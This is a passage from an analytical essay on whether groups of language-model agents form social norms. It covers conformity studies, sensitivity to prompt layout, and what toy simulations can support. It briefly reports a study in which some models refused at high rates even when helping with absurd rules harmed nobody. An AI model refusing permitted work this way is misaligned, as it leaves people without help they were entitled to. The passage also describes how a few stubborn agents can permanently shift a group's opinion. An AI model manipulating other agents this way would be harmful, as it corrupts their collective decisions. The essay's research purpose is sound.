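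Flint and colleagues call these mismatches "collective misalignment". According to City St George's, the London university where Flint works, the term refers to a gap between what individual agents prefer and what their group settles on, not a departure from human values. The study used letters and word pairs, so it is weak evidence that groups of well-behaved agents would adopt harmful goals.

### Three tests for a norm

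Two of the tests that Anagnou and Salge propose for a norm, the second and third below, came up earlier. Researchers can apply all three without knowing how the agents work internally:

1. Do the agents' choices become more alike?
2. Does the pattern disappear when agents can no longer affect anything that matters to one another?
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions end differently?

They apply the tests to an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025), based on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity. A language model reads a question that it answers correctly on its own, followed by the unanimous wrong answers of several other "participants". It often switches to the wrong answer, so its behaviour moves towards the group's. But the other participants are just text written in advance. They can't respond to the model, so their reactions can't be maintaining the pattern.

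Anagnou and Salge call this an "emulated regularity". People conform partly because others judge them, and the model has learned to conform from text that such people wrote. In this case, the model is repeating a human habit from its training data, not a particular experiment. They also describe work by Bito and colleagues (2026), in which five of six models conformed more when others' reactions seemed to matter, for example when a ballot was named instead of secret. If the same models could reward or punish one another, a norm might form.

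De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let agents influence one another without giving them payoffs. In a group of 50, one agent at a time sees everyone else's opinion and chooses between two options. Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

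$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority and $h$ how much they favour the first option. This formula fitted almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

Suppose $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$. An agent chooses the favoured option 60% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 6% of the time when 90% of the group supports the other option. A group that starts with more than about 60% of its members on the disfavoured option will usually stay there. With $h=0.3$, the group would move to the favoured option from any starting point.

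Groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B showed both kinds of behaviour. When groups started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to self-identification, but when 90% of agents started on biological sex classification, nearly all groups stayed with it. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups chose renewable energy whatever the starting point.

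In an example about gender, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones, and the group's new opinion persisted after they removed the added agents. They warn that small numbers of hostile agents can permanently change a group's opinion, but the attackers in this example made up 41% of the enlarged group. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that conformity can also reduce accuracy: an agent deciding on behalf of a group did worse as the number of opponents grew.

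De Marzo's agents pass the first test, and they pass the third if groups start from an uneven split. But they cannot reward or punish one another, so their shared opinion is not a norm by the definition used here. Anagnou and Salge think the naming game passes the second test because agents have points to lose and affect each other's points by matching or not. But that judgement is based on the game's rules, since nobody removed the payoffs to see whether agents would still agree. De Marzo's groups agreed without payoffs, so groups in the naming game might too, which makes it harder to show that the game passes the second test.

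Even with payoffs, a mismatch between two agents' choices is a weak sanction. Both agents choose at the same time, so neither is reacting to a violation, and both lose the same number of points. The result is closer to a coordination convention, such as driving on the left, than to a norm like the one against littering.

Anagnou and Salge find that groups of 24 pass the third test because different runs settle on different names, but only weakly, because runs settle on some names more often than others. Groups above Flint's threshold fail because they always choose the same word. Anagnou and Salge call this pattern "social scaffolding" rather than a norm, meaning that agents' reactions maintain it but the way the agents interact determines the outcome.

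I find this part of the definition less convincing. It means that 24 agents can have a norm while 20,000 agents that behave identically do not. Flint calculates that, with GPT-4o and Phi-4, a large group already using either word in any pair would keep using it. Real groups rarely start with no history, so two firms' agents could inherit different words and each keep their own. The third test helps explain why a group has a particular pattern, but whether that pattern is a norm should depend on what maintains it.

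### Who decides what is at stake?

Anagnou and Salge also point out that experimenters usually tell the agents what to want. In the naming game, the prompt rewards matching, so it isn't surprising that agents learn to match. The result shows that language models can sustain a shared pattern when they are given a reason to, but it doesn't show which norms they would form without one. Many human experiments also use artificial payoffs, but we know much more about what people care about outside the laboratory.

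In real use, an agent may have several aims and no score to maximize. Anagnou and Salge describe a procurement agent that should "get a good deal" but is also inclined to help the supplier's agent. Nobody has told it how to weigh these aims, so its training largely determines the balance. The norms that emerge among many such agents could depend on that balance, which an experiment with fixed payoffs would not reveal.

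The same limitation applies to Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami's (2024) work on Axelrod's metanorms, which Anagnou and Salge describe as showing that language model agents can evolve metanorms too. Successful strategies spread, as in Axelrod's model, so the experimenters again decide what counts as success. When the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheats were themselves punished. Horiguchi and colleagues attribute this to other agents seeing such punishment as "behavior that disrupted order".

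With only ten runs, the true rate of such collapses could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In Axelrod's program, agents can punish only defectors and those that fail to punish, whereas language model agents can decide that punishing is itself an offence. The collapses also differ from the result Axelrod reported, so the agents in those two runs were probably not repeating it. The other eight runs are harder to interpret, because the models' training data may well have included descriptions of Axelrod's work.

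Removing the payoffs doesn't rule out contamination. Takata and colleagues (2025) placed GPT-4o agents near a bar without telling them that they wanted to go in. The agents began to share hashtags, and some left the bar for the good of the group. But the prompt called it the "El Farol Bar", the name of a well-known puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar. The agents behaved the same way when the prompt said only "Bar", though Anagnou and Salge note that the agents could still have recognised the situation.

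Anagnou and Salge suggest running matched versions of an experiment with and without explicit payoffs, and comparing models before and after instruction tuning, to find out what behavior models bring to the experiment. I would add a version in which the familiar answer loses points, as in Bin Tareaf's tests, because an agent can have learned what to do from its training data even when it is given no explicit goal.

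### Agents outside the laboratory

Agents also interact on live platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite research that found structures and statistical patterns there resembling those of human social networks. The agents learned from text that people wrote, much of it on social networks, so we would expect some resemblance even if they formed no norms of their own.

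Human involvement makes live platforms even harder to interpret than experiments. If 50 agents start using the same slogan, they may have copied one another, their owners may have asked them to use it, or they may all run on a model that tends to produce it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the agents' instructions and a record of what each agent had read before it posted.

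Anagnou and Salge suggest using logs from real multi-agent systems to reconstruct a particular moment and replay it. Researchers could then apply the second test to the replay. A company could do this more easily with its own agents than an outsider could with a public network, where the instructions and models belong to many different owners. Researchers should measure what agents do rather than what they say, because a language model may apologise when criticised, promise to change, and then carry on as before.

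## How much do language model simulations change with prompt, model and seed?

In language model simulations, changing only the layout of a prompt has reduced one model's rate of cooperation from nearly 100% to less than 25%, but hardly affected another model. The seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, usually matters less, but it can determine the outcome when each generation of agents learns from the last.

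### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. The prompt described each agent as strategic and seeking to maximise its own payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times.

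When pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, those given a bullet-list description cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given a paragraph. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a larger study the team published in October, reports cooperation rates of 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agents with bullets also earned about half as much, although both descriptions told them to maximise their payoff.

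The October study also varied how the prompt presented the game and the history of play. One version of the instructions used the standard labels "cooperate" and "defect", another described the actions as cooperating fairly or exploiting, and a third described them in terms of risk. The prompt gave the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table below gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

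| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

In May, Ye and colleagues had reported a shift of only about 1 point for DeepSeek. That figure is probably the gap between the paragraph and bullet layouts, while 7.7 is the largest gap among all three. Either way, a team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout hardly matters.

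Moral framing raised cooperation most consistently. The format of the history had small effects in three of the models. Gemini's 13.8-point difference was not significant, but that doesn't show the effect is small. It could be chance, or a real effect that 30 runs were too few to confirm.

### Why the gap grows when agents play each other

The researchers also had single agents play fixed opponents, including one that always cooperates. Against that opponent, an agent gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 agents given the table earned exactly 2.00 points more per round than those given the paragraph, which is only possible if the first group always defected and the second never did. Agents given bullets defected about 27% of the time.

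So the paragraph and the bullets differ by 27 points against a partner that never reacts, and by 75 points against a copy. Retaliation could account for most of the increase. Suppose each agent with bullets has a 27% chance of defecting in any round, and after the first defection by either player both defect for the rest of the game. Average cooperation over ten rounds is then

$$\frac{0.73}{10}\sum_{t=0}^{9}0.73^{2t}\approx 16\%,$$

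which is not far from the 23% observed. Real agents may sometimes forgive, which would raise the figure. Agents with the paragraph almost never defect first, so they have nothing to retaliate against.

Ye and colleagues found the same kind of amplification in Claude and Gemini when they averaged over all four fixed opponents. In DeepSeek, the gap between layouts shrank by about 9 points when agents played each other. Testing a prompt on one agent at a time can therefore underestimate or overestimate its effect on a group.

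### An echo chamber

The other case study simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents saw recent posts from their direct neighbours and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The study scored how much agents interacted with others of similar opinion, with 0 meaning they mixed at random and 1 meaning they interacted only with their own side.

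In the May paper, the starting network clearly affected GPT-5.2 agents. As the researchers linked more like-minded agents to each other, the final score rose from 0.14 to 0.25 and then 0.29. The share of interactions within the same side rose from 46% to 54% and stayed there. People with like-minded friends also hear more agreement, so this effect is not a flaw in the simulation.

Placing supporters or opponents of regulation in the best-connected positions did not significantly change the score. It did change the share of same-side interactions, which was 76% with supporters in those positions and 69% with opponents. These networks had the same numbers of links and similar clustering to the network with a 54% share, so some other difference between them and that network seems to affect the share more than who holds the best-connected positions.

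The results for smaller settings changed between the two papers. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised the score by 0.030, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the number of posts made a difference of only 0.001, and activity made a significant difference of 0.068. The October study used matched seeds and corrected for multiple comparisons, which the May paper had not done. Matched seeds can reveal effects that noise had hidden, and a correction can remove a finding's significance, but neither explains why the estimated effect of feed size nearly vanished. A single sensitivity test with 30 runs per condition can evidently misidentify which settings matter.

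The October study also tested layout. Describing GPT-5.2 agents in prose instead of bullets lowered the score by 0.194, much more than any change in activity, memory or feed size. The agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time under both layouts, but replied to or reposted the same target only 55% of the time. Checking only how often agents posted and replied would have missed the change.

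### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether agents could develop cooperation that depends on reputation. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units. In every round, half of them act as donors, and each recipient gets double what the donor gives up. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't repay the donor later. But donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

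After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. Over ten generations, cooperation rose on average among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then collapsed.

Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs. Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They suspect that cooperation needs a certain level of initial generosity to grow. First-generation agents gave 44% and 47% of their resources in the two failed runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. That pattern fits a threshold, but even if initial generosity had no effect,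 there would be a one in ten chance that the two least generous runs were the two that failed.

The ranking of the models stayed the same when donations were worth 1.5 or 3 times as much to the recipient. But when donors saw only the recipient's last action, cooperation rose less with Claude and did not rise with Gemini.

In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Groups running Gemini punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Groups running Claude ended up richer, but punished in only 0.06% of encounters, about four times across all five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have helped them, or the difference may be chance, since the runs varied so much.

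It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore rise or fall even if the program picked survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes the same gap and adds a neutral condition without selection to its own experiment.

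All three models have since been replaced, and nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of the donor game on 2026 models. The old ranking is weak evidence of how their successors would behave. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, for example, one small model from Alibaba's Qwen family cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while a later release of the same size cooperated in every round.

### Three reproductions of a fishing game

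GovSim, a simulation of shared resources introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), has had more scrutiny. In its best-known scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so each agent can safely take 10 tons a month. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

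Piatti and colleagues reported that all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource. They also found that agents did better when a "universalization" prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing scenario with eight of the original models and reproduced both results. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept fish in the lake for all 12 months, while the other six models emptied it within two. With the universalization prompt, three of those six kept fish in the lake for the full year. The study used only three runs per condition, but the outcomes were so uniform that more runs would probably not have changed the results.

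A second version kept the same mathematics but changed the story, so that five housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their house unlivable. Of 11 models that played both versions, only three always lasted the year in the fish version, but eight did in the rubbish version. A researcher who had started with the rubbish version would have concluded that most language models can manage a shared resource.

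Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents gave more weight to avoiding a loss than to securing a gain. They also noticed that the agents discussed taking turns in the rubbish scenario but never in the fishing one. Household rotas are common in the text that models learn from, so the rubbish scenario may simply have prompted a familiar solution. Translating the fishing instructions into Japanese, by contrast, made little difference.

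The mix of models also mattered, in a way that tests of uniform groups did not reveal. Groups made up entirely of DeepSeek-V3 or entirely of GPT-4-turbo did almost perfectly. When one agent ran the weaker GPT-4o-mini alongside four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group still lasted the year, but four GPT-4-turbo agents with the same weak member depleted the lake after about four months.

Two later reproductions narrowed the original conclusions. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that some recent small models succeed, among them a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. So the finding that only the largest models cooperate was true of the models available in 2024. The universalization prompt helped again, but mainly because it tells agents the largest total catch that the lake can sustain. Prompts with explicit figures like this consistently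 beat abstract ethical ones, so the improvement is poor evidence that moral reasoning makes agents cooperate. Van Erven and colleagues, in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, likewise found that older models benefit a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones cope better without them. Models trained to reason also did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

### Comparison with people

These studies test whether a result stays the same, not whether it resembles human behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg's critical review, first released in 2025, calls validation "the central challenge for generative social simulation" in its title. Bin Tareaf cites the review for the observation that researchers rarely test how sensitive their simulations are. Ye and colleagues cite it for the point that language models may make agents more lifelike while adding new sources of uncertainty, such as cultural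 bias and hidden internal workings.

Bin Tareaf's benchmark, published in August 2026, checks realism and sensitivity as well as contamination. It runs 12 small models through five games with published human results, in 9,115 total runs. For most of the human averages, Bin Tareaf set in advance how close a model had to come to count as a match.

In the public goods game, which shows the main pattern, four agents each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each point contributed gives every member 0.4 points. People contribute about half their points at first, then less and less over ten rounds. Eight of 11 language models matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven of them contributed more at the end than at the start. In a traditional rule-based model, whose agents contribute if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as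 they do among people.

In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison, contributions rise when people can pay to fine each other. But of the nine language models that allowed a comparison, four had lower final contributions when punishment was available, and the falls tended to be larger in models that spent more on punishing. Together with Gemini's losses in the donor game, this is a reason to test how AI agents use punishment before relying on them to enforce norms.

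The models matched people no better on other measures. No model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell in the human range of 20% to 50%, and only one of 12 models made offers close to the human average in the ultimatum game. Seven models had a measurable tipping point in the naming game, but none of those points fell between 21% and 25%, the range Centola's team found in people.

For sensitivity, Bin Tareaf separated changes of form from changes of content. Changes of form, such as turning a persona into a table, significantly affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes of content, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111. Form mattered rarely, but some of the effects were very large:

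- Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B.
- Putting the persona in a table stopped Phi-3 from forming conventions, which it had done in 90% of runs.

Negative results were fragile as well. Llama 3.1 never formed a convention under standard conditions, but always did with a selfish persona.

The 8 in 71 result seems inconsistent with the large layout effects that Ye and colleagues found. One likely reason for the difference is that Bin Tareaf reformatted a neutral persona, which gives a model little to act on, while Ye and colleagues told agents to be strategic. Bin Tareaf also ran each altered condition only ten times and so could have missed moderate effects.

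In the prisoner's dilemma, the seed mattered much less than the model. For ten of the 12 models, cooperation rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points or less, while the standard deviation between models was 36 points. The donor game probably varied more between runs because each generation builds on the last, so early differences can grow.

Bin Tareaf grades findings on three levels. Only the formation of conventions reached the second, by surviving most changes in at least three model families. No finding reached the third, which also requires a match with human data. The analysis plan that Bin Tareaf posted before the first run did not include this grading scheme. Because the models are so small, the scores don't carry over to the leading models of late 2026. The human data come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and a model that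 misses those averages might still resemble people elsewhere.

### How much sensitivity is acceptable?

Defenders of these simulations can fairly reply that every method's results depend on some of the researcher's choices. Survey results depend on question wording, and those of older agent-based models depended on tie rules and mutation rates. Ye and colleagues agree but point out that other fields have developed routine checks for this sensitivity, and they propose an audit scheme for language model simulations. Their results support the defenders' more hopeful claim that sensitivity differs between models and that researchers can measure it. However, their two papers disagree, which suggests that researchers will have to measure it more than once.

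Some sensitivity to wording may be realistic. People also respond to how someone describes a choice, and calling an action "exploiting" tells them how others will judge it, so a simulation of people in which moral language had no effect would be suspect. But the size of the effect has to match too. If moral framing raises cooperation by 19 points in GPT-5.2 and by 5 points in people, the simulation exaggerates the effect. To compare the sizes, researchers would have to give people the same three descriptions of the game, which neither Ye's team nor Bin Tareaf did.

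Variation between runs can also be informative, and is one of Anagnou and Salge's tests for a norm. Claude's three successes and two failures may reflect two stable outcomes of the donor game. To check this, researchers could start many groups at different levels of generosity and see whether the groups end up in two clusters.

A 75-point difference between instructions written as a paragraph and as a bullet list is much harder to defend as a model of people. But it is a real property of GPT-5.2, which matters if the question is how AI agents themselves behave. A firm that used GPT-5.2 for negotiations could make its agents far less cooperative just by reformatting their instructions.

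## What can a toy model support about real AI systems?

A toy model leaves out almost everything about the world except the mechanism its builder wants to study. Axelrod's 20-agent model of a society and both silly rules simulations are examples. Such a model can show that an outcome is possible, but claiming that the outcome occurs among real AI agents, or that developers should build agents in a certain way, requires evidence from outside the model. For the three alignment claims in the opening section, most of that evidence does not exist yet, and some of the existing evidence weighs against the claims.

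### Possible, explained or predicted

Around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling studied segregation in American cities by moving two kinds of counters around a board. He moved a counter if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate blocks, which proved that mild preferences can be enough to divide neighbourhoods sharply. Many people had assumed that only strong prejudice could do this. But Schelling could not tell from the board what had divided Chicago, where strong prejudice may well have been the cause.

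To explain a particular case, a modeller has to show that the model's mechanism was at work there and that it explains the facts better than the alternatives. Farmers in Bali agree through their temples on how to share water, and religious practice holds them to these agreements. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing observed this system and then helped to build a simulation that compared it with other arrangements. Because the agreements existed, the simulation could help explain why they worked, but it gave no reason to expect farmers elsewhere to organise water sharing through temples.

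A model counts as predictive only if it succeeds on data the modeller has not seen, because anyone who knows the answer can keep adjusting a model until it fits. Centola's team met this condition when it predicted how large a minority must be to overturn a convention. Neither silly rules study attempted such a test, so for now both support only a claim about what is possible.

A model that shows what could happen is easily taken as a forecast or a basis for policy advice. The Limits to Growth, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, presented a model in which delayed feedback between population, industry and natural resources could end in collapse. The report stated that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers took them as forecasts, and critics attacked them as failed ones. Macy and Sato used their results to warn the United States about mobility and later called them existence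 proofs. Ye and colleagues divide claims based on language model simulations into exploratory probes, claims about mechanisms and claims about policy, with each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. The claim that AI agents should punish people who break norms is a policy claim, so by their standard it needs the strongest evidence.

### What a mere possibility can teach

A toy model can change the mind of someone who thought an outcome was impossible. For example, the 2018 silly rules study gives a reason to doubt that a rule without material effects can only burden a group, but it doesn't show how often such rules help real groups.

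*No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) argues that a very simple model cannot teach us about a real target unless we add information or presuppositions about that target. Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation fits this argument, because it changed people's minds only once combined with what they already knew, which was that families move house and care to some degree who lives next door. For silly rules, we would need to know whether the people who enforce a dress code also enforce the rule against theft, and nobody has supplied that information.

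The economist Robert Sugden is more hopeful. He thinks a good model describes a "credible world", one that could be real given what we know, and that we reason from it to the real world much as we reason from one city to another. If mild preferences divide every imaginary city we can think of, and real cities are divided too, it is reasonable to suspect the same cause.

This defence works less well for AI agents. Readers can judge whether Schelling's city is credible because they have spent their lives among people who choose where to live. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of large groups of AI agents. Language model simulations make the problem worse, because their agents write like people and so seem credible whether or not they act like people.

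### Do agreeing models count as evidence?

Researchers can also build several models with different simplifications and see whether they agree. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that we can find truth where models with independent false assumptions produce the same result. In the philosopher Michael Weisberg's later, more detailed account, a researcher looks for a result that several models share, identifies the structure they have in common, states how that structure is linked to the result, and tests whether the link holds when the parameters change.

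In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend this practice by sorting assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism, and the modeller hopes they are realistic. Galilean assumptions remove outside influences, as when a physicist ignores friction. Tractability assumptions only make the calculation manageable. A result that depends on tractability assumptions is suspect, since there is often no other reason to make them.

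Their main example comes from economic geography, where models predict that firms cluster together if transport is cheap, economies of scale are large and market power is strong. Some models assume that the cost of transport rises in a straight line with distance. Others assume that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are wrong in different details, but they share the realistic idea that transporting goods further costs more. Firms cluster in both kinds of model, so the clustering probably doesn't result from either unrealistic detail.

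The 2018 silly rules model makes an assumption that should be tested this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they had agents treat the share of punishers as fixed to keep the model tractable, although the share changes whenever someone leaves the group. An agent therefore gives its first meeting as much weight as its latest. A rebuilt model could have agents gradually discount old meetings. If silly rules still helped groups through a scare, this simplification would be less likely to explain the result.

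In *Buyer beware* (2011), the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue that supporters of robustness analysis have greatly exaggerated its power, and that it is a method of discovery rather than confirmation. They point out that some false assumptions always remain untested. For example, the ecologist Henry Horn checked one false assumption in a well-known model of how forests change, that a new tree immediately replaces a dead one, but not the others. They also question whether a few variants from one modeller's standard toolbox could be independent evidence.

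In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) rely on a community of modellers with different backgrounds, some of whom will try to break a result. They concede that agreement among models is not empirical confirmation, and that it has value only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. But they reject the demand that researchers replace every false assumption, because no model could meet it. By that standard, a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant could not represent gravity at all.

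Kuorikoski and colleagues (2010) required that, once we take into account whether a result is true, one model's success should not change the chance that another succeeds. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that this kind of independence is unfeasible, and that even a weaker version of the argument from independence fails in most cases, if not all. For example, if punishment sustains cooperation in two norm models, and neither lets agents punish those who cooperate, that omission could produce the result in both. Anyone who has seen the first model succeed should therefore expect the second to succeed too, whether or not the result is true of people.

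*Robustness Redux* (Odenbaugh 2013) adds a dilemma for modellers who replace a doubtful assumption. If the new assumption is true, they could have used it from the start, and if it is another idealisation, the doubt returns.

Two unrealistic models can be informative together when their assumptions are wrong in opposite directions. In Nowak and May's grid model, all players update at once, and in Huberman and Glance's version they update strictly one at a time. Real groups do neither. If cooperation survives under both extremes, as it did when the reward for defecting was low enough, the timing of updates probably isn't what produces it. At the higher reward, cooperation collapsed when players updated one at a time, which showed that timing mattered. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that finding a result fragile can sometimes be at least as valuable as finding it robust.

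Sugden raises another objection, that robustness analysis only compares models with each other and so cannot connect any of them to the world. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, answer that a model is better understood as an aid to reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and that varying it tests how reliable the reasoning is. On this view, a robust silly rules result would justify more confidence that, if the same people enforce silly and important rules and the other core assumptions hold, silly rules help an uncertain group. Testing whether the same people do enforce both kinds of rule requires fieldwork rather than more models.

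### How far should a result change anyone's mind?

Some arithmetic helps to see what is at stake in this dispute. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that silly rules help real groups through periods of doubt. A modeller then reports a simulation in which they do. If the claim is true, the modeller would have got this result 90% of the time. If it is false, the modeller would still have got it 70% of the time, because there are many settings to choose from and people tend to publish the ones that work. The reader's new degree of belief should be

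$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.7}=\frac{0.27}{0.76}\approx36\%.$$

The simulation has hardly changed anything, since the reader would have expected to see the result either way. Now suppose that audits, in which researchers vary the doubtful choices and rebuild the program, would catch most false results, so that only 20% of the time would a false claim still produce a success. Belief then rises to

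$$\frac{0.27}{0.27+0.7\times0.2}=\frac{0.27}{0.41}\approx66\%.$$

A failure would be informative too. If the result did not survive the audits, belief should fall from 30% to about 5%.

Adding more models is a poor substitute for audits. Five unaudited models with fully independent errors would together raise belief to about 60%, less than one audited model would. If all five shared the same flaw and so always produced the same result, belief would stay at 36%.

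The remaining 20% is harder to reduce because it includes cases where the program works exactly as described but people do not behave as the mechanism requires. Changing a tie rule or a learning rate would not reveal this problem. If experiments with people cut the 20% to 5%, belief in the claim would reach about 89%. All these numbers are invented, because nobody knows how often norm modellers get a positive result for a false claim. But the comparison holds for a wide range of values, and it explains why a surprising result from an unaudited program deserves so little weight.

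### Four steps from a simulation to a design

An argument from a simulation to advice for AI developers has four steps. The result must hold in the model, the mechanism must operate in human groups, the same mechanism must operate in AI agents, and the proposed design must follow. Even if each step were 80% likely to hold given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance of being sound. The table applies these steps to the three claims.

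| Step | (a) Dense rules make norms easier for AI to learn | (b) AI agents should take part in sanctioning | (c) AI agents that ignore silly rules could destabilise groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds in the model | For learning about enforcement, not for learning the rules | No simulation, but simple arithmetic supports it | No simulation, but the 2018 model allows it |
| Operates in human groups | Untested | Yes, people refuse to deal with cheats | Untested (weakest step) |
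| Operates in AI agents | Current evidence is unfavourable (weakest step) | Varies greatly between models | Unclear |
| Design follows | A modest version does, without the simulations | Other designs could do the same job (weakest step) | Only if the customs are harmless |

In claim (a), the step from people to AI agents is weaker than the step before it. The earlier step is untested, but researchers have examined this one and found discouraging evidence.

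### Claim (a): dense rules and learning

Claim (a) requires a newcomer to learn by watching others get punished. In NormGym, the test with hidden norms in a café or shop, language models mostly failed to learn this way, and further training barely helped. In the debating club experiment, newcomers copied harmless quirks that nobody enforced. A group with 50 silly rules would give such agents many more things to misread.

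A more modest recommendation from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still holds. They suggest that AI systems may need models of human rules that include silly ones. As an example, they imagine an AI system learning to make arrows by watching the Awá. A common method, inverse reinforcement learning, works out what goal a person's behaviour serves. A system trained this way might conclude that the goal is a straight, hard arrow, and leave out the smoked feathers and the dark colours. Its arrows would fly well but offend the whole village.

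That is sensible advice, but it follows from the ethnography and doesn't depend on the simulations. The ethnography describes a man who was mocked for making his arrows differently. An AI system has to know about silly rules because people punish those who break them, whether or not these rules also make other norms easier to learn.

### Claim (b): AI agents as punishers

A small calculation supports the argument, in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that cheats would lose less business if AI partners replaced human ones. Suppose a firm could raise its profit from each partner by 40% by flouting the law, but 60% of its human partners would then leave. It would keep only 40% of its partners at 1.4 times the profit, or 56% of what it earned before, so it obeys. If AI agents that never leave make up a share $s$ of its partners, flouting the law pays when

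$$1.4\,[1-0.6(1-s)]>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s>52\%.$$

The part of the argument about people is also fairly well supported. The essay's example is merchants who enforced contracts by refusing to trade with anyone known to break them, often without help from a state.

Whether AI agents would punish the right people depends on the model. Lazar describes a study in which users asked for help getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules. The researchers made sure that helping in these cases would harm nobody, and added control cases where refusal was justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok also hardly distinguished the cases, but it tended to help, even with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better. The study measured refusals to help a user rather than refusals to trade with a firm, but both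 require an agent to recognise when a rule deserves enforcement.

Even an agent with good judgement might not make a good punisher, because there could be a million copies of it, all making the same mistakes. Suppose 100 buyers each have a 5% chance of believing a false accusation against a supplier. If they decide independently, the supplier loses about five customers. If all 100 use the same AI model and it judges every case alike, the supplier has a 95% chance of losing nobody and a 5% chance of losing everyone. The average loss is the same, but few suppliers could survive losing every customer.

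The essay addresses part of this problem by proposing "Model Specification Institutions". Groups such as citizen assemblies or expert panels would write and update standards for AI agents and answer the agents' questions as cases arise. For example, an agent could ask a state service whether a valid court order exists against a supplier. The agent would then act on a ruling rather than a rumour, and the supplier could appeal to the court.

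But once such a service exists, it is less clear that AI agents need to punish anyone on their own initiative. They could report what they know and leave the decision to their owners, or stop trading only when a court requires it. Either might preserve enough of the deterrent. A central list is also dangerous because whoever controls it can tell millions of agents whom to avoid. The essay proposes that democratic procedures, not AI developers, should determine who sits on these bodies, but this would help much less in a failing democracy than in a working one. Claim (b) is therefore weakest in its last step. The essay gives a good argument that the loss of human punishers matters, but it does not compare its remedy with the alternatives.

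### Claim (c): ignoring silly rules

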